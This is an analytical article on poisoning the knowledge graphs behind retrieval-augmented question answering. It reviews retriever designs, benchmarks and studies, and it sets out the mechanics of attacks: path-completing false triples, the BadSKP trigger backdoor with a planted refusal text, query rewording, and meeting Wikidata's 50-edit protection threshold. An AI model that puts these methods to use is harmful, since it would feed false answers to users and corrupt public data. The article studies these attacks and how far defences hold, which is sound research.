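# Poisoning the knowledge graphs that language models consult to answer questions

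## How a language model answers questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes, which represent entities such as people, places or sports teams, connected by labelled relations. On its own, a language model answers from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it retained from training, which has gaps, goes out of date and is mixed with invention. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first looks up material relevant to the question and gives the model both. This is called KG-RAG when the material comes from a knowledge graph. Poisoning the graph means inserting false facts so that the system finds them and answers wrongly. The possible effects of an insertion depend on how the system searches the graph, which varies considerably between designs.

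### Triples, paths and hops

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact in the form (head entity, relation, tail entity). Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, give an example that needs two of them: where is the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series? One triple links the 1946 World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals through a relation for championships. Another links the Cardinals to Busch Stadium through a relation for a team's arena. The question names the World Series, so the World Series is the topic entity, the point from which the search of the graph starts. The chain of triples from there to a candidate answer is a reasoning path:

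1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena → Busch Stadium

The relation path is the chain's sequence of relations without the entities, here "championships → arena". Each triple in the chain counts as one hop, so this is a two-hop question.

One relation path can fit several reasoning paths. In Freebase, the graph used in this example, the same two relations also lead from the 1946 World Series to Roger Dean Stadium. A lookup therefore returns two candidates, and the language model has to choose between them. In the published example it chose Busch Stadium, the benchmark's answer. ChatGPT, without the graph, answered Sportsman's Park, which Luo and colleagues present as a hallucination, although the Cardinals did play there in 1946. In this literature, "correct" means matching the benchmark's answer, which usually comes from the graph itself.

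### Retrieval first, then the answer

*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an early study of poisoning in KG-RAG, describes the usual scheme in two steps. Given a question q and a graph G, a retriever selects a subgraph, G_q = Retriever(q; G). The model then answers from the question and that subgraph, a = f(Prompt[q, G_q]). The subgraph can be a handful of paths, a connected piece of the graph or a loose list of triples, and most systems write it into the prompt as text. The model has no access to the rest of the graph, so if the retriever misses the triples that lead to the answer, the model can only fall back on the knowledge stored in its parameters.

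*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested how the triples in a prompt affect accuracy. Canedo gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions over the public graph Wikidata, each with 50 triples. Replacing about half of the triples with facts about unrelated entities, while keeping those on the path to the answer, changed accuracy by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the whole subgraph with an unrelated one lowered accuracy from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. When the prompt restricted them to the supplied facts, accuracy fell from 0.579 to 0.005. The order of the triples and the size of the subgraph had no measurable effect, and the syntax mattered only for one-hop questions. These results suggest that accuracy depends mostly on whether the path to the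 answer reaches the prompt. However, the test was small, and Canedo built the subgraphs from the known correct queries, without a retriever.

### Five ways to choose the evidence

RoG, the system that Luo and colleagues introduced with the baseball example, starts from a plan. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to read a question and write the relation paths most likely to lead to the answer. RoG keeps the top three. A plain search then starts at the topic entity, follows each relation path wherever the graph allows it, and passes every reasoning path it finds to the model. In symbols,

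P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q),

where z runs over relation paths. The second factor is the planning step, and G does not appear in it. The plan fixes the relations, and the entities are whatever the graph holds at the moment of the lookup. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage, because relations change less than entities do and the system always picks up the latest facts.

The lookup also retrieves many wrong entities. When Luo and colleagues skipped the model's final reading and took every entity at the end of a retrieved path as an answer, the share of correct answers found (recall) rose from 75.8% to 79.9% on the benchmark WebQSP, but the share of given answers that were correct (precision) fell from 74.8% to 46.9%. A good part of RoG's accuracy therefore comes from the model filtering the candidates after retrieval.

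*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, GCR, that uses the graph to restrict what a model can write. The system first collects all paths of up to two hops from the topic entity and stores them in a prefix tree, which records the possible continuations of each beginning. A small fine-tuned model then writes reasoning paths token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At each step, the system sets a token's probability to zero unless some stored path continues with that token. After "1946 World Series → championships →", the model can write a team's name only if the graph has that link. The small model produces ten paths, each with a tentative answer, and a second, general-purpose model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) reads them and gives the final answer.

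Luo, Zhao and colleagues describe the result as reasoning with zero hallucination, meaning that every path the model writes exists in the graph. The constraint has a real effect. When they removed it, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ, the harder of their two benchmarks, came with a path that existed. But their definition assumes that facts in knowledge graphs are "usually verified". The prefix tree cannot test that assumption, so a false triple can be retrieved like a true one.

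SubgraphRAG, introduced in *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024), retrieves individual triples instead of paths. A small neural network scores each triple near the topic entity separately, using numerical representations (embeddings) of the question, the head, the relation and the tail, plus an encoding of how far the head and tail are from the topic entity in each direction along the links. The system keeps the 100 highest-scoring triples, on average 2.3% of the candidates, and lists them in the prompt of an unmodified language model. The selected triples don't have to connect. For the baseball question, the system could select the link from the Cardinals to Busch Stadium without selecting the link from the World Series to the Cardinals.

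In Li and colleagues' tests on WebQSP, the triples SubgraphRAG retrieved contained 94% of the correct answer entities, compared with 81% for RoG and 55% for G-Retriever. Li and colleagues developed SubgraphRAG themselves, and by default it keeps a generous number of triples. On CWQ, though, it still led when it kept only as many triples as the others.

*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) requires the retrieved subgraph to be connected. The system compares the question's embedding with that of every node and link and gives prizes to the closest matches, with the largest going to the best match. Each link also has a fixed cost. The system then looks for the connected subgraph with the largest total of prizes minus costs, an optimisation problem called the prize-collecting Steiner tree. An entity that does not resemble the question can be included because it connects two that do, as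 the Cardinals could connect a World Series to a stadium. On WebQSP, this method cuts the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18.

The model receives this subgraph in two forms. A graph neural network compresses it into an embedding that goes before the prompt, and the system also writes out the nodes and links as text. Zhao and colleagues mention only the embedding in their description of G-Retriever, and they suggest that it may make the system harder to steer with false triples. He and colleagues' own tests show that both inputs matter. The share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 70.5% to 54.6% without the graph encoder and to 57.0% without the text. Parts of the design remain in use. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) reuses the Steiner-tree step, and *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related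 Question Answering* (2026) keeps both inputs but uses a different encoder.

In Think-on-Graph the language model does the searching. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have it name the topic entities and then work outward in rounds:

1. The system lists all relations attached to the current entities, and the model picks the most promising ones.
2. The system lists the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again picks.
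3. The model judges whether the paths so far suffice. If they do, it answers, and if not, another round begins.

The published settings keep three paths at a time and stop after three rounds. If the model still classifies the evidence as insufficient, it answers using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. It can also combine the two sources in one answer. When asked about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra, the model found no relation for majority parties in the graph, so it used the graph to find Australia's prime minister and supplied his party from its parameters.

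Walking the graph this way takes many model calls. Luo, Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 11.6 per WebQSP question for Think-on-Graph, compared with two each for RoG and GCR. A successor, Think-on-Graph 2.0, retrieves text along with the triples, according to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025).

These five designs date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested with models such as Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The retrieval steps depend less on the particular model used, except in RoG and GCR, where a fine-tuned model proposes the paths.

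### Curated and text-built graphs

Freebase and Wikidata are curated graphs. People and organised imports supply the facts, and the relations come from a common vocabulary. This vocabulary makes a plan like "championships → arena" possible, because each label means the same thing throughout the graph. Freebase holds around 126 million triples over 88 million entities, with about 20,000 kinds of relation. Wikidata draws on public sources, and its users can edit it.

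To build a graph from text, systems such as LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG use a language model to extract entities and relations from a collection of documents. The resulting graph depends heavily on the extractor. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) compares what three tools extracted from the same article on the life cycle of butterflies. GraphRAG produced separate nodes for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". OpenIE, an older extraction method, produced nodes such as "They" and "Next time".

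Near-duplicates of this kind break reasoning paths, because a search that reaches one of them may find no link to the next. Merging them can introduce errors, since a fact about female butterflies (that they lay eggs) would then apply to all butterflies. Gao and Metaxas have a model search the graph much as Think-on-Graph does, but also let the search jump to nodes with similar embeddings where no link exists. A triple in such a graph is at best as accurate as the source text and the extraction, so a retriever has to tolerate errors even when nobody has poisoned the graph.

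### The benchmarks and what the scores mean

Much of the work on KG-RAG uses two sets of questions over Freebase. WebQSP comes from Microsoft Research, where Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, introduced it. CWQ, or Complex WebQuestions, followed in 2018 with longer chains. Luo, Li and colleagues give these figures:

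| | WebQSP | CWQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training questions | 2,826 | 27,639 |
| Test questions | 1,628 | 3,531 |
| One hop | 65.5% | 40.9% |
| Two hops | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Three or more hops | 0% | 20.8% |
| One correct answer | 51.2% | 70.6% |
| Two to four correct answers | 27.4% | 19.4% |
| Five to nine correct answers | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Ten or more correct answers | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The hop counts for CWQ are less reliable than they seem. Li and colleagues report that 65.9% of its questions take two hops and only 6.1% take three or more.

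Two features of the data inflate the systems' scores. First, the prepared versions that Zhao and colleagues use attach to each question a piece of Freebase around its topic entity, about 4,200 triples on average, so the retriever starts in the right part of the graph. Second, more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training set, and RoG was trained on both benchmarks. When Li and colleagues retrained RoG on each training set separately, the share of WebQSP questions for which it gave at least one correct answer fell from 86.7% to 82.2%.

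Six measures recur in the results:

- Hit is the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears anywhere in the output.
- Precision is the share of the given answers that are correct, averaged over questions.
- Recall is the share of the correct answers that the system gives, averaged the same way.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.
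- Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the first answer given is correct.
- Exact match is the share of questions for which the given answers are exactly the correct ones, with none missing and none added.

Li and colleagues found that several earlier papers report Hit under the name Hits@1. The two metrics can differ by several percentage points. Luo, Li and colleagues list RoG's Hits@1 on WebQSP as 85.7%, but when Zhao and colleagues ran RoG on the same benchmark, they measured a Hit of 85.9% and a Hits@1 of 79.6%.

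The choice of measure matters most when a question has several correct answers, as about half of the WebQSP questions do. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a system gives both plus a false one. Hit and recall stay perfect, and so does Hits@1 as long as the false answer does not come first. Precision drops to two thirds, F1 to 0.8 and exact match to zero. The apparent damage from an attack that adds wrong answers without removing the right ones can therefore range from none to severe, depending on the measure.

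## What counts as a poisoned triple, and who can insert one

One added link can be enough to change an answer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The correct answer is the United States, since the town in the title is in Massachusetts. An attacker adds a link between Manchester and England, which completes a path from the film to the United Kingdom, and the system answers "the United Kingdom".

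The new triple looks harmless because England does have a Manchester, but this node represents the town in Massachusetts, so the triple is false. Anyone who checked only the names, and not which entity the node represents, would accept it.

### Three conditions

A triple counts as poisoned if it is false, if someone inserted it on purpose to mislead, and if it can change a system's answer to at least one question. For a system S, a graph G and a set of inserted triples P, the last condition is

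S(q; G ∪ P) ≠ S(q; G) for some question q.

The condition applies to the whole set because a false two-hop path may consist of two new triples, neither of which has any effect alone. It also requires only a possible change, because one model may retrieve the triple and ignore it while another uses it.

Zhao and colleagues' formal definition is looser about truth. It requires that an inserted triple be absent from the graph, but such a triple may be true, since every large graph lacks many true facts. Their criterion for a successful attack is stricter, because no correct answer can remain in the output. A system that lists both the United States and the United Kingdom has therefore withstood the attack, even if one of those answers is wrong.

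A false triple does not necessarily change a model's answers. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained question-answering models with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, then froze the models and altered every link in the graph by swapping relations between links, substituting implausible relations, or attaching links to the wrong entities. In another version, they deleted all but ten links. On the multiple-choice benchmark OpenBookQA, a model called MHGRN scored 68.0% with the original graph and 62.0% without any graph. With the altered graphs it scored between 67.0% and 67.7%, including 67.6% with only ten links left. The improvement from using a graph is therefore very unlikely to have come from the facts in it.

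The results on a second benchmark, CommonsenseQA, were less striking. The original graph raised MHGRN's accuracy from 53.4% to 57.2%, and all four simple alterations eliminated that gain. Only a fifth method, which used reinforcement learning to find alterations that keep accuracy high, preserved part of it (55.5%).

Raman and colleagues wanted to find out whether such models use a graph the way people assume, rather than to cause wrong answers. Their results made that assumption doubtful. This matters for poisoning because false facts in a graph can't mislead a model that doesn't use the graph. However, their models compressed the graph into an embedding and chose among given options. KG-RAG systems that write triples into the prompt seem to depend on them more, judging by Canedo's test with unrelated subgraphs.

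### Hard cases

An extraction error can be as false and damaging as a poisoned triple, but nobody intended it. Zhao and colleagues point out that noisy extraction and faulty entity linking (matching a name to the right node) put false triples even into private graphs. Merging "female butterflies" with "butterflies" is an error if the extractor does it by accident, but poisoning if someone worded a document to cause it. The resulting triple is identical in both cases, so one could distinguish them only by the triple's provenance.

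Outdated facts are stale rather than poisoned, because they were true when someone added them. For example, a neglected graph might still list Sportsman's Park as the Cardinals' current stadium. But someone who added that link today in order to mislead would meet all three conditions.

Irrelevant but true triples are easy to exclude. They aren't false, and in Canedo's test they barely affected accuracy.

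A true triple chosen to mislead is harder to classify. Roger Dean Stadium, the other candidate in the baseball question, is where the Cardinals hold spring training. If Freebase had lacked that link, an attacker could have added it to mislead the system about the team's home ground. The definition excludes this triple because it is true, at least on a generous reading of the relation. The drawback is that the attack would work the same way and a fact-check would not catch it. Zhao and colleagues' formal condition would include the triple.

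When a fact is disputed, such as which country a contested territory belongs to, there may be no agreed truth for a triple to violate. Experiments avoid this problem by treating the benchmark's answer as correct, but it is hard to avoid outside a benchmark. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, built a vandalism detector for Wikidata and used reverted edits as their signal of vandalism. They estimate that half of the reverted edits in edit wars, where editors keep reverting one another, are honest attempts to undo damage. They could not separate these automatically, so they dropped all reverted edits from edit wars, along with edits that people had made and then reverted themselves. The two filters removed 57.7% of the edits originally labeled "reverted".

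### Attacks that work differently

Deleting a true triple can also produce a wrong answer, because it breaks the path to the correct entity and leaves the model with its parametric knowledge or a competing candidate. But deletion can't create a path to an answer the attacker has chosen. Attacks on embedding models that predict missing links have a different target. They corrupt the data from which the embedding model learns to score links, and no language model is involved in answering questions from the graph.

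An attacker can also leave the graph alone and reword the question. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite benchmark questions without changing the correct answer, for example by reversing the order of the hops or adding a distracting condition. Their main target was GNN-RAG, in which a graph neural network picks candidates from the retrieved subgraph and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model writes the answer. On CWQ, the share of outputs containing the correct entity fell from 52.9% to 0.68%. (They call this exact match, but it is more lenient than the usual exact-match measure.) The correct entity was still in 74% of the retrieved subgraphs. When they supplied the original subgraph with the reworded question, the score returned to 52.8%, so almost all of the loss came from retrieval.

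The size of that drop is puzzling, because the new subgraphs overlapped heavily with the old ones (0.885 on a scale from 0 to 1). Not every design drops as far. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves by matching patterns of relations, still scored 59.2%. The harm is also limited because attackers mostly spoil the answers to their own questions, unless they control something between the user and the system. A poisoned triple, by contrast, stays in the graph and can affect everyone who asks.

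In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) distinguish misleading evidence, backdoors that act only when a trigger is present, and prompt injection, where the planted text is an instruction that the model may obey. A poisoned triple is misleading evidence, whereas an instruction hidden in the text attached to a node is prompt injection. Such an instruction is neither true nor false, and it works by replacing the user's question.

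Lyu, Han and colleagues tested such an instruction in *BadSKP* (May 2026). They added text meant to provoke a refusal to the node for Cornell University, then asked ten questions about the university, using Llama 2 7B as the model. RoG, Think-on-Graph and StructGPT, which give the model the graph only as text, refused to answer. G-Retriever and GNP, which also use a graph embedding called a soft prompt, answered correctly. When Lyu and colleagues replaced G-Retriever's soft prompt with zeros or random numbers, it refused too. This gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' guess that the embedding makes G-Retriever harder to steer, though ten questions about one entity is very little evidence.

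BadSKP, the attack that gives the paper its name, goes through the soft prompt itself. It is a backdoor tied to a trigger entity, so the system is meant to behave normally until a question concerns that entity. The attack proceeds in three steps:

1. The attacker finds the internal state of the language model that goes with the desired behaviour, such as a refusal.
2. An optimisation then searches for node embeddings around the trigger entity that push the model towards that state.
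3. A second search looks for fluent text with nearly the same embeddings. The attacker appends it to the trigger entity and to as many as 15 new nodes linked to it.

In a stronger variant, the attacker also supplies a tampered version of the software module that produces the soft prompt, for example through a public model repository.

With an untampered module and Llama 2 7B, BadSKP made G-Retriever refuse 93% to 100% of questions about four trigger entities, while two text-only attacks caused refusals on 0% to 3%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that text-only attacks are largely ineffective against this design, but their other results support this less clearly. When the attacks aimed for irrelevant answers instead of refusals, the text-only attacks succeeded on 33% to 62% of questions with G-Retriever, compared with 88% to 100% for BadSKP. With GNP, the better text-only attack succeeded on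 79% to 88%, and BadSKP on 80% to 91%. The soft prompt seems to block injected refusals far better than it prevents irrelevant answers.

BadSKP adds nodes and links to the graph, but it works because of text tuned to an embedding, and that text need not state any false fact.

### What the attacker may know and do

These studies grant the attacker quite different powers:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Kumar and Mishra |
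| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the graph | Adds triples | Adds nodes and links, extends node text | None |
| New entities | No | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of the system | None, not even its answers | Retriever, graph encoder and language model | Sees the answers only |
| Knowledge of the questions | Exact question, without its correct answer | Trigger entity and sample questions | Exact question |

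Lyu and colleagues rightly describe their setting as a worst case. Zhao and colleagues call theirs a black box because the attacker can see and edit the graph but cannot see the retriever, the model or the prompt. The setting is less opaque when the target is RoG, because the attack generates its relation paths with RoG's own planning model, so the attacker has a copy of one of the target's components. They consider this fair because the attacker never observes the deployed system. The attacker must also know the question in advance, which is realistic for common questions but much less so for rare ones.

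Two further restrictions are meant to keep the attack inconspicuous. The attacker can only add triples, and must build them from entities and relations already in the graph, because a new entity would be more likely to attract attention. Zhao and colleagues also justify ruling out deletion by saying that graphs such as Wikidata require additional permissions for editing or deleting. Wikidata's records don't support this claim. The dataset that Trokhymovych and colleagues compiled from human edits between September 2021 and September 2023 includes more than 530,000 removals of content, 14% of them by anonymous editors. A real attacker there could often remove the correct triple as well as add a false one, but the experiments don't test this combination.

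The better argument for only adding triples is stealth. In the same dataset, other editors had reverted 11% of additions, 29% of changes and 35% of removals. The true rates are lower, because Trokhymovych and colleagues kept every reverted edit but only a sample of the rest. The order is still informative, although additions may survive more often simply because more of them are made in good faith.

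### Who can write to a graph

Kumar and Mishra consider write access "a strong and often unrealistic capability", but how realistic it is depends on the graph. Google closed Freebase in 2016, so nobody can poison the public source behind WebQSP and CWQ, and the experiments alter local copies. The staff who maintain a company's private graph can write to it, as can whoever controls the data pipelines that feed it. Lyu and colleagues add outside suppliers who sell or publish a graph for others to use. These routes are plausible scenarios, not recorded incidents. When a graph is built from text, anyone who writes a source document can cause a false triple without access to the graph, though the result depends on what the extractor takes from the text.

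Wikidata, which people can edit without registering, is the clearest case of open access. It has about 119 million entries and around 24,000 volunteers, according to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. Trokhymovych and colleagues report about ten edits a second. Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker for Wikipedia and its sister projects, lists 12 November 2025 as the date for introducing temporary accounts on Wikidata. On the English Wikipedia, an edit by a logged-out user now appears under a generated account name instead of an IP address, as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) explain in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*.

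Wikidata editors agreed to semi-protect every item that 500 or more Wikimedia pages use, and to keep the list of heavily used but unprotected items secret, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. To edit a semi-protected item, an account must be at least four days old and have made at least 50 edits, a threshold that moeepsilon requested in *Wikidata $wgAutoConfirmCount and $wgAutoConfirmAge*. The 50-edit rule still applied in September 2023, when a translator reported being locked out of an item in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Unable to edit and add newly translated language page to the original*. A patient attacker could meet this rule by making 50 harmless edits.

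Few Wikidata items are also protected against such edits. An undated count on Wikimedia Phabricator found 48,097 items with indefinite semi-protection, roughly 0.04% of the 119 million entries. Wikidata stores a triple with its head entity, so a false link from Manchester to England would be stored on Manchester's item, and protecting the items for England and the United Kingdom would not prevent it. Relations have their own pages, called properties, and editors have asked for all of them to be semi-protected in another Phabricator request.

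### Vandalism on Wikidata

The closest real-world case to a poisoned triple is a prank. In 2017 someone vandalised Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got "Despacito", a pop song, as Trokhymovych and colleagues recount. The edit looks deliberate. No language model of the current kind was involved, but the false fact reached users by the same route it would take through one, with a public edit followed by a lookup that returned a wrong answer.

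A false value can also remain visible after editors correct it. Before protection of heavily used items began in 2019, someone changed the Russian label for Russia to a nonsense word, which then appeared in thousands of Russian Wikipedia articles. Editors reverted the change within an hour, but according to the report on Wikimedia Phabricator, many readers still saw it because the pages updated slowly.

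That edit changed a label, not a triple. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) found that labels, descriptions and aliases were the main targets of vandalism until about April 2015, when malicious edits to them fell sharply. Vandalism counts are therefore a weaker measure of false triples than they appear to be.

The counts are also hard to interpret. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) reports 11,043 edits labelled as vandalism in a two-month test set, but 1,287 of them come from one user's run of erroneous edits. Spot checks suggested that vandalism by unregistered users tends to be obvious, while vandalism by registered users is subtler and hard to tell from honest mistakes. All the detectors in the competition did worse on registered users, a group that would include an attacker who registers and adds one plausible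 link.

Not every edit is checked by a second person. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, in a sample of 1,000 Wikidata edits that fed into the English Wikipedia's list of recent changes, the software had approved 96.5% automatically because of who made them. Of the rest, roughly equal numbers had been approved by a person and left unchecked. Trokhymovych and colleagues calculate that to catch 99% of the vandalism in their test data, patrollers would have to review 55% of edits with the detector then in use and 29% with the new one.

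The most important figure here would be how long a false triple survives, but the evidence is only relative. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that vandalism lasts more than twice as long in other languages as in English text, but they did not give the durations. Entries about people attract more problematic edits than other entries, with a revert rate 46% higher.

Language models can now use Wikidata directly. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops it, has converted Wikidata's statements into embeddings that developers can use for retrieval-augmented generation. Saadé (2025), who manages AI projects there, presented a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The server lets a model search Wikidata, retrieve an entity's relations and run database queries. A live query can return a false triple until someone reverts it,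 which may take minutes or days. A copy stored in that time keeps the triple until its next update.

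## Completing a false path from the question to a wrong answer

In a graph the size of Freebase, a false link between two random entities would almost never come up when a system looks for the answer to a particular question, so an attacker has to choose which links to add. In the attack that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2025, the attacker first picks a wrong answer, then adds whatever links are missing from a reasoning path between the question's topic entity and that answer.

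Formally, for a question q with the correct answer a\*, the attacker looks for a small set of false triples T̂ such that

Â = KG-RAG(q; Ĝ) and a\* ∉ Â, where Ĝ = (E, R, T ∪ T̂).

Â is the set of answers that the system gives, and E, R and T are the entities, relations and triples already in the graph. The attack adds triples to T but no new entities or relations. The objective requires the correct answer to be absent from Â, but the method only adds rival paths and leaves the path to the correct answer intact. The correct answer therefore disappears only if the retriever or the language model drops it.

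### How the attack builds a path

For the earlier question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, a good wrong answer would be Fenway Park, the home of the Boston Red Sox, who lost that series.

To find such answers, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 over several rounds for five incorrect but plausible entity names per question. They then used approximate string matching to link the names to entities already in the graph, since the attacker may not add new ones. To be plausible, an answer mostly needs to be the right type of entity. If the question asks for a country and the false path ends at a person, the model can use its own knowledge to reject the candidate, even when the retriever has returned it. Choosing the answers in advance also helps the researchers tell whether the attack worked, because a system that answers "Fenway Park" after the attack has probably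 followed the planted path, whereas some other wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake.

One weakness is that the attacker doesn't know the correct answers, so the method has no check that GPT-4's suggestions are wrong. If one of them is right, the attacker adds a true triple. This is most likely for questions with many correct answers, and 12% of the WebQSP questions have ten or more.

The attacker then has to guess which relations the system will follow. A general model such as GPT-4 is poorly suited to this because it doesn't know how the graph labels its relations. Zhao and colleagues instead describe a model trained to maximise

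(1/|W\*|) Σ\_w Σ\_i log P(r\_i | r\_1, …, r\_{i−1}, q),

where W\* is the set of shortest relation paths between the topic entity and the correct answer of a training question, w runs over that set, and r\_i is the i-th relation in w. In other words, the model learns to write, relation by relation, the shortest routes that lead from questions to their answers. They didn't have to train one, because RoG's planning model has the same objective and is publicly available.

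For the baseball question, the model would produce "championships → arena". The attack follows every relation in this path except the last, going from the 1946 World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals. It then uses the last relation to link the team to the wrong answer, adding the triple (St. Louis Cardinals, arena, Fenway Park). For a relation path r\_1, …, r\_l, the new triple is (e\_{l−1}, r\_l, â), where e\_{l−1} is an entity that the search reaches after l − 1 steps and â is the target answer. On a one-hop path, the attack adds the false link directly to the topic entity.

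An attacker who extends a true partial path needs to add only one false triple per path, however long the path is, and the system's search already passes through the point where that triple is attached. RoG retrieves every path that matches its plan, so it would return Fenway Park together with Busch Stadium.

Sometimes the graph has no match for the beginning of a relation path, or too few places to attach the answer. The attack then picks a random entity e′ from the graph as a bridge. For a two-hop path, it adds both (e\_q, r\_1, e′) and (e′, r\_2, â), where e\_q is the topic entity. The relation labels are still in the right order, which is all RoG's search checks. But a random bridge can produce an absurd claim, such as a river winning the World Series, that a human reviewer would probably notice. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the attack needed bridges, so it is hard to judge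 how inconspicuous the inserted triples were overall.

The attack could add up to four triples for each of the five target answers, so at most 20 per question. In the formal description the limit applies to each question, but in the experiments it applies to each answer. Twenty triples are about 0.5% of the average Freebase subgraph that comes with a question.

### Results for four systems

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on RoG, GCR, G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG, using all test questions in WebQSP and CWQ. RoG and G-Retriever kept their own fine-tuned language models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the final answers in GCR and SubgraphRAG. G-Retriever has no CWQ results because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours.

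In the table, each cell gives the score in percent on the original graph, then the score on the poisoned one.

| | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hits@1 | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoG, WebQSP | 85.87 → 75.61 | 74.00 → 34.16 | 76.06 → 63.86 | 70.34 → 38.06 | 79.61 → 48.46 | 45.76 → 8.85 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 89.80 → 85.75 | 77.56 → 69.52 | 74.61 → 69.63 | 71.07 → 63.94 | 78.50 → 69.10 | 44.29 → 34.52 |
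| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 72.36 → 67.38 | 66.42 → 54.92 | 54.47 → 47.96 | 52.39 → 46.31 | 64.47 → 59.58 | 31.88 → 25.86 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 80.28 → 75.98 | 73.96 → 55.08 | 68.05 → 62.14 | 66.94 → 50.22 | 76.66 → 66.15 | 51.29 → 27.52 |
| RoG, CWQ | 64.94 → 47.95 | 56.64 → 35.95 | 57.57 → 43.58 | 54.86 → 36.45 | 56.87 → 39.96 | 47.18 → 26.71 |
| GCR, CWQ | 62.50 → 57.46 | 52.24 → 46.73 | 57.34 → 52.06 | 52.31 → 46.93 | 52.96 → 47.35 | 36.82 → 31.44 |
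| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 56.61 → 50.86 | 52.63 → 43.58 | 50.99 → 45.28 | 49.74 → 41.82 | 53.87 → 46.25 | 41.57 → 32.91 |

Every score fell, but by very different amounts. RoG lost 46% of its F1 on WebQSP, SubgraphRAG 25%, G-Retriever 12% and GCR 10%.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the drop in SubgraphRAG's exact match. One passage reports relative drops of 65% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ, but the scores in the results table imply drops of 46% and 21%. Another passage also gives 46% for WebQSP, so the larger numbers are probably left over from an earlier draft.

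GCR's clean scores on CWQ are low. Luo and colleagues, who introduced GCR, reported a Hit of 72.7% and an F1 of 60.9% with ChatGPT as the final model, about ten points above the clean scores here. The other three systems' clean scores are close to those that Li and colleagues measured. GCR's low baseline doesn't invalidate the comparison before and after the attack, but GCR may not have been running at its best.

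To test whether the design of the path matters, Zhao and colleagues also tried 20 random corruptions per question, in which they took triples containing the topic entity and replaced the other entity with a random one. This had little effect on WebQSP, where RoG's F1 fell from 70.34% to 67.38% and G-Retriever's fell by 0.19 points. The damage on CWQ was greater than their description of the effect as marginal suggests. RoG's Hit fell from 64.94% to 56.36%, half as much as in the real attack, and the proportion was also close to half for GCR and SubgraphRAG.

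The comparison doesn't show which part of the method makes the attack effective. A random corruption usually has the wrong type and doesn't complete a path to a chosen answer, so it differs from the real attack in several ways. Zhao and colleagues didn't test random entities at the end of well-chosen paths, or plausible answers at the end of random ones, though either test would have been more informative.

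### Why RoG loses the most

The attack runs RoG's own planning model with the same prompt, and poisoning the graph can't change RoG's plan because the plan doesn't depend on the graph. The attacker should therefore get nearly the same relation paths that RoG will follow. RoG's large losses show what happens when the attacker can predict the search almost perfectly, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when the attacker has to guess.

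The planner may also give the attacker information about the test questions that the attacker is not supposed to have. It was trained on both benchmarks, and Li and colleagues found that each one's training questions overlap with the other's test questions. Its training therefore included the shortest paths to the correct answers of many test questions. The attacker never receives the answers themselves, but the planner predicts the paths to them unusually well. Zhao and colleagues could have checked how much this matters by using a planner trained on one benchmark to attack the other.

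The other systems are a better guide to how the attack works without a copy of the target's planner. They aren't entirely independent of that planner, because GCR's path-writing model and SubgraphRAG's triple scorer also learned from shortest paths between topic entities and answers. G-Retriever's retrieval step involves no training.

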